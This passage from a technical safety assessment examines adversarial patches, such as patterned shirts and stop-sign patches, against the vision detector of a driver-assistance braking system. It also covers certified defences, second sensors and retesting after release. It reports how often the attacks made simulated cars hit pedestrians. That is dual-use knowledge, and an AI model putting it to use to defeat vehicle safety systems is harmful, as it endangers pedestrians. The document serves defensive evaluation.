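The finding that earlier attacks were harmless to the whole vehicle applies only to stop signs. Wang and colleagues also tested a published attack that uses a patterned shirt, which they placed digitally on people in real videos. With the original pattern, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47 percent of runs on average over three detectors. After the redesign, it did so in 82 percent. The results for YOLOv5, the family to which SMIRK's detector belongs, were:

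| Car's speed | Collisions, original pattern | Collisions, redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The table of pedestrian results has no runs with an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the pattern caused. Still, collisions rose enough after the redesign to show that the choice of pattern matters a great deal.

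A developer can't apply these rates to SMIRK, which has no tracker and brakes on its first accepted detection. Suppose a shirt hides its wearer in 90 percent of images. If the misses are independent, SMIRK would miss the wearer in all 27 images of a long approach only 6 percent of the time. If the shirt instead hides some wearers in every image and others in none, SMIRK would miss 90 percent of wearers. Only a closed-loop test of SMIRK could show which figure is closer.

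#### A defence on the road and in the simulator

Wu and colleagues tested AdROD in a closed-loop simulation, with a car approaching a stop sign that carried an adversarial patch at 20 to 40 km/h. Without AdROD, the car missed more stops at higher speeds. With AdROD running continuously, it missed none. With a version that saves computation by switching on only when needed, the car missed a stop at 40 km/h. It missed more at that speed when this version could process only 5 to 10 images a second, a range that includes SMIRK's rate of 10.

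The continuous version takes 13 times as long per image as an ordinary detector and processed only 5.4 images a second on the embedded computer that Wu and colleagues used. The faster version processes 69 images a second when there is no attack, but it starts the defence only after an object it was already tracking suddenly disappears, so it would not protect a pedestrian whom the detector never found.

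AdROD also did much worse when somebody else collected the data. In Wu and colleagues' outdoor test with a printed patch, the attack succeeded in 2.5 percent of images against the continuous version. In a third-party vehicle security challenge, with a different camera and a car moving at 20 km/h, a similar attack succeeded in 31 percent. The second test used a wider lens, so the sign looked smaller, and Wu and colleagues had made new patches for it. A manufacturer should expect a similar drop in performance when an outside team tests its defence.

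The three attack studies cover pedestrians much less thoroughly than they cover signs:

| Study | Tests on pedestrians | Tests on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | Simulated people, images only | Simulated vehicles and traffic signs, images only |
| Wang and colleagues | Shirt added digitally to real videos, then closed-loop simulation | Printed stop signs, then closed-loop simulation |
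| Wu and colleagues | Patches added digitally to photographs | Stop signs in print and in closed-loop simulation, and cars and traffic lights in digital images |

None of them drove a real braking system towards a mannequin in a printed jacket, which is the test the sample clause needs most. Testers could use the same kind of mannequin as in the regulatory tests and change its clothing.

### Certified recall

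A certificate covers every pattern that an attacker could print within a stated area. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to certify a detector against patches that hide objects. The method works with an ordinary detector and doesn't try to recognise the patch.

#### How covering parts of the image gives a guarantee

ObjectSeeker draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, once with each side of the line covered. It therefore runs the detector on 120 partial images, as well as on the complete one.

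Wherever a small patch is, at least one of the lines misses it, so at least one partial image excludes it entirely. The attacker cannot influence what the detector finds in that partial image, so if the detector can recognise a pedestrian from the part that remains, no pattern on the patch can prevent it.

To certify a pedestrian in a test image, a program checks every position the patch could occupy. For each position, it looks for a partial image that excludes the patch but still lets the detector find enough of the person. The pedestrian is certified only if the program finds one for every position. Certified recall is the fraction of objects present that are certified.

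The proof also has to deal with the final step, in which ObjectSeeker merges duplicate boxes. The attacker can create misleading boxes in the partial images that do contain the patch, and these could displace a good box. Xiang and colleagues prove that the output will still include a box covering more than a share T of the object if

(0.6 × area of the good box − area of that box outside the object) / area of the object > T.

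Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector finds only the left half, a box of 20 by 100 pixels. The left-hand side of the condition is then 0.6 × 2,000 / 4,000 = 0.3, so whatever the attacker prints, some box in the output will cover more than 30 percent of the person. The main results set T at zero, so covering any part of the object is enough. This is much more lenient than the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, though a partial box can be enough to justify braking.

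#### The certified figures

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on COCO, which has 80 kinds of object, and on VOC, a similar public collection with 20. The attacker could place one square patch that took up 1 percent of the image. They set the detectors to an ordinary recall of 80 percent on VOC and 60 percent on COCO. The ranges show the results for two detectors:

| Position of the patch | Certified recall, VOC | Certified recall, COCO |
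|---|---|---|
| On the object | 18.0–22.5 percent | 11.7–15.5 percent |
| Close to the object | 46.7–55.2 percent | 24.8–28.8 percent |
| Far from the object | 58.9–68.0 percent | 34.9–41.5 percent |

A printed jacket belongs in the first row, and a patterned board at the roadside belongs in one of the other rows. In a small test on 200 VOC images, certified recall fell to 5 percent when there were two patches of half the size on the object.

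These figures are far below 99 percent, and low ordinary recall explains only part of the shortfall. On VOC, certified recall with a patch on the object is about 60 percentage points lower than ordinary recall. Xiang and colleagues found that this difference stayed about the same when they varied ordinary recall. If it also held at 99 percent ordinary recall, certified recall would be around 40 percent.

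*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the improvement over earlier work as 10 to 40 percentage points, but the earlier defence certified only 2 to 33 percent of objects in the same tests.

The true adversarial recall may be higher than the certified figure, because a failed proof doesn't mean that a successful attack exists. When Wu and colleagues attacked a detector protected by ObjectSeeker, using COCO photographs of people, the rectangular patch succeeded in 52 percent of cases, so adversarial recall in that test was at most 48 percent. The two studies used different detectors and patches, so 12 to 16 percent and 48 percent are only rough bounds, but both are far below 90 percent.

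#### Would it work for SMIRK?

A square patch covering 1 percent of SMIRK's camera image measures about 60 by 60 pixels. An adult 24 metres away is about 65 pixels tall, so the patch would cover nearly the whole person, and no detector could be expected to find them. A jacket panel 40 cm wide and 50 cm high occupies about 15 by 18 pixels at that distance, less than 0.1 percent of the image. SMIRK would need a new certificate for patches of a realistic size.

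The spacing of the lines would also be a problem. In SMIRK's image, 30 horizontal lines are about 16 pixels apart, while an adult at 78 metres is about 20 pixels tall, so only one or two lines would cross the person. A partial image without the jacket might contain just a head or a pair of legs a few pixels high. Certified recall at long range would probably be very low.

However, SMIRK needs only one accepted detection to brake. Suppose the developer could certify 20 percent of images. If certification succeeded independently in each image, at least one of 27 images would be certified in 99.8 percent of encounters. If it depended entirely on the person and the jacket, that would happen in only 20 percent of encounters. Nobody can tell from single photographs which case is closer to reality, so a developer who wants to use certificates should compute them for whole approaches. The proof must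 also cover the safety cage, which could reject a half-hidden pedestrian as unfamiliar.

#### The cost on ordinary inputs

With a target of 99 percent, losing one percentage point of ordinary recall would double the number of misses. Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker lowers average precision by about one point, for example from 94.3 to 92.9 percent on VOC, but this score combines recall with precision. In Wu and colleagues' comparison on COCO, ordinary recall was 52.0 percent with ObjectSeeker and 51.5 percent without it, while precision fell slightly. The method therefore doesn't seem to reduce ordinary recall, at least on photographs of everyday objects.

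Its main drawback is computing time. Wu and colleagues measured a processing time 97 times that of an ordinary detector. At that ratio, SMIRK's detector would have to run in about 1 millisecond to stay within its limit of 100 milliseconds per image. Xiang and colleagues reduced the total to 40 milliseconds on VOC by optimising the software and running the partial images in parallel on eight graphics processors, but that is a lot of hardware for an emergency braking system.

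#### Later certificates

More recent work on masking extends what a certificate can cover but does not close the gap for pedestrian detection. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, a method that can also certify images the network mislabels. "Detection" in the title refers to detecting the attack, and HiCert deals with labels instead of boxes around objects. It guarantees a warning when a patch changes the label in a harmful way, but a braking system that received the warning would still have to decide whether to brake.

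*MRCert* (2026) covers certification after deployment, when the input already contains a patch. This is closer to road conditions, where the system has no clean version of the scene. But certifying a pedestrian detector's recall requires proof that some box will cover the person, as in ObjectSeeker, which Wu and colleagues still used for comparison in August 2026.

### Does a second sensor solve the problem?

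A printed pattern has no obvious effect on radar, so a car with both radar and a camera might seem safe from printed jackets. Whether it is depends on what the radar can do without the camera. Suppose the camera system finds 99.5 percent of ordinary pedestrians but only 10 percent of those in a patterned jacket. The radar finds 99.5 percent of both groups, and the two sensors fail independently:

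| Rule for braking | Ordinary pedestrians | Pedestrians in the jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 99.00 percent | 9.95 percent |
| Either sensor is enough | 99.998 percent | 99.55 percent |

SMIRK follows the first rule, because its radar can't apply the brakes alone. A jacket that defeats the camera system therefore defeats SMIRK.

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how much independence matters by testing OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system with public code, in simulation. The attacks concerned other vehicles and lane markings, and the simulations included no pedestrians. In one group of 120 runs, the car approached slower traffic at 50 mph (80 km/h), and they altered the software's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead to imitate a patch on that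 vehicle's rear. Without any safety intervention, every run ended in an accident.

| Safety intervention | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Emergency brake using the falsified distance | 19 percent |
| Driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds | 40 percent |
| Emergency brake with an independent sensor | 100 percent |

The 100 percent is a best case, because Chen and colleagues assumed that the independent sensor always gave the correct distance, and a vehicle is an easier target for radar than a child. Not all of the accidents were due to the attack, since OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without one. Still, the gap between 19 and 100 percent is large enough to show that a second safety function helps little if it relies on the same corrupted data.

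The driver, who is also SMIRK's backup for missed pedestrians, prevented only 40 percent of these accidents, and only 53 percent when Chen and colleagues shortened the reaction time to 1 second. Their simulated driver also reacted to collision warnings, which SMIRK doesn't give.

Letting SMIRK's radar brake alone would protect people in printed jackets but would also cause more ghost braking. Chen and colleagues' scenarios don't measure the increase, because there was always a real vehicle ahead. The developer could limit ghost braking by letting the radar act alone only from about 1.2 seconds before impact at 70 km/h. By then, most objects that only looked dangerous have left the car's path, though a steel plate in the road would still trigger the brakes.

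A better second sensor would detect people by something other than their appearance in visible light. A thermal camera, or a lidar with its own detector, could apply the brakes independently and would be less likely to brake for a plate. The developer would have to test both sensors against the same clothing, because an attacker who knows about them may look for a material that affects both. Each added trigger also adds false alarms, so the limit on ghost braking has to apply to the combined system.

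### What reopens the verdict after release

The result of an adversarial test applies only to the version of the system tested and the attacks known at the time. The manufacturer should test again after any of three kinds of event.

#### A model update

After any change to the network, thresholds, cage, camera or image rate, testers should repeat the earlier attacks and then develop new ones for the updated system. Repeating the old attacks is quick, but passing them is weak evidence that the updated system is robust. Lian and colleagues found that newer detectors resisted many older patterns, and Wang and colleagues showed how much redesigning an attack can achieve. Testers also have to recompute any certificate, because it depends on what that detector finds in each partial image.

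An update, such as retraining the detector on patched images, can also lower ordinary recall. Wu and colleagues' detector trained on patched people had an ordinary recall of 49.9 percent on COCO, down from 51.5 percent for the original. A loss of 1.6 percentage points would put even a perfect detector below a 99 percent target, so the developer also needs to repeat the ordinary tests after an update.

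#### A new attack

New adversarial patterns continue to appear. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (April 2026) describes patches meant to work on pedestrian detectors other than those used to design them. Such attacks weaken the argument that a manufacturer's detector is safe because its network is secret.

The manufacturer should first check whether a new attack falls within its threat model. If it does and recall drops below the target, the claim no longer holds for any car with that network, even if nobody has used the attack on a road. If the attack falls outside the threat model, somebody has to decide whether the threat model is still reasonable. A certificate is more durable because a new pattern on a patch of the certified size and shape can't invalidate it.

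#### A missed pedestrian in the field

A 99 percent target allows one miss in every 100 encounters, so a single miss doesn't show that the system falls short of it. But the miss may be the first sign that the system regularly misses a particular group of people. The manufacturer can check by dressing a mannequin in clothing similar to the missed pedestrian's and repeating the approach. If the system detected people dressed this way 99 percent of the time, three or more misses in ten independent repeats would occur in only about one in 9,000 such tests. Three or more misses would therefore be strong evidence of a specific weakness, whether or not anybody intended the clothing to evade detection.

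The manufacturer will learn of such cases only if the car records them. A log of detections would omit them, because a missed pedestrian produces no bounding box and triggers no braking. A system like SMIRK could save the camera images whenever the radar reports an object on a collision course and the car doesn't brake, or whenever the driver brakes hard before the system does. Most of these recordings will show harmless objects, but the rest will show pedestrians the system missed, and the manufacturer can add those recordings to the next round of tests.
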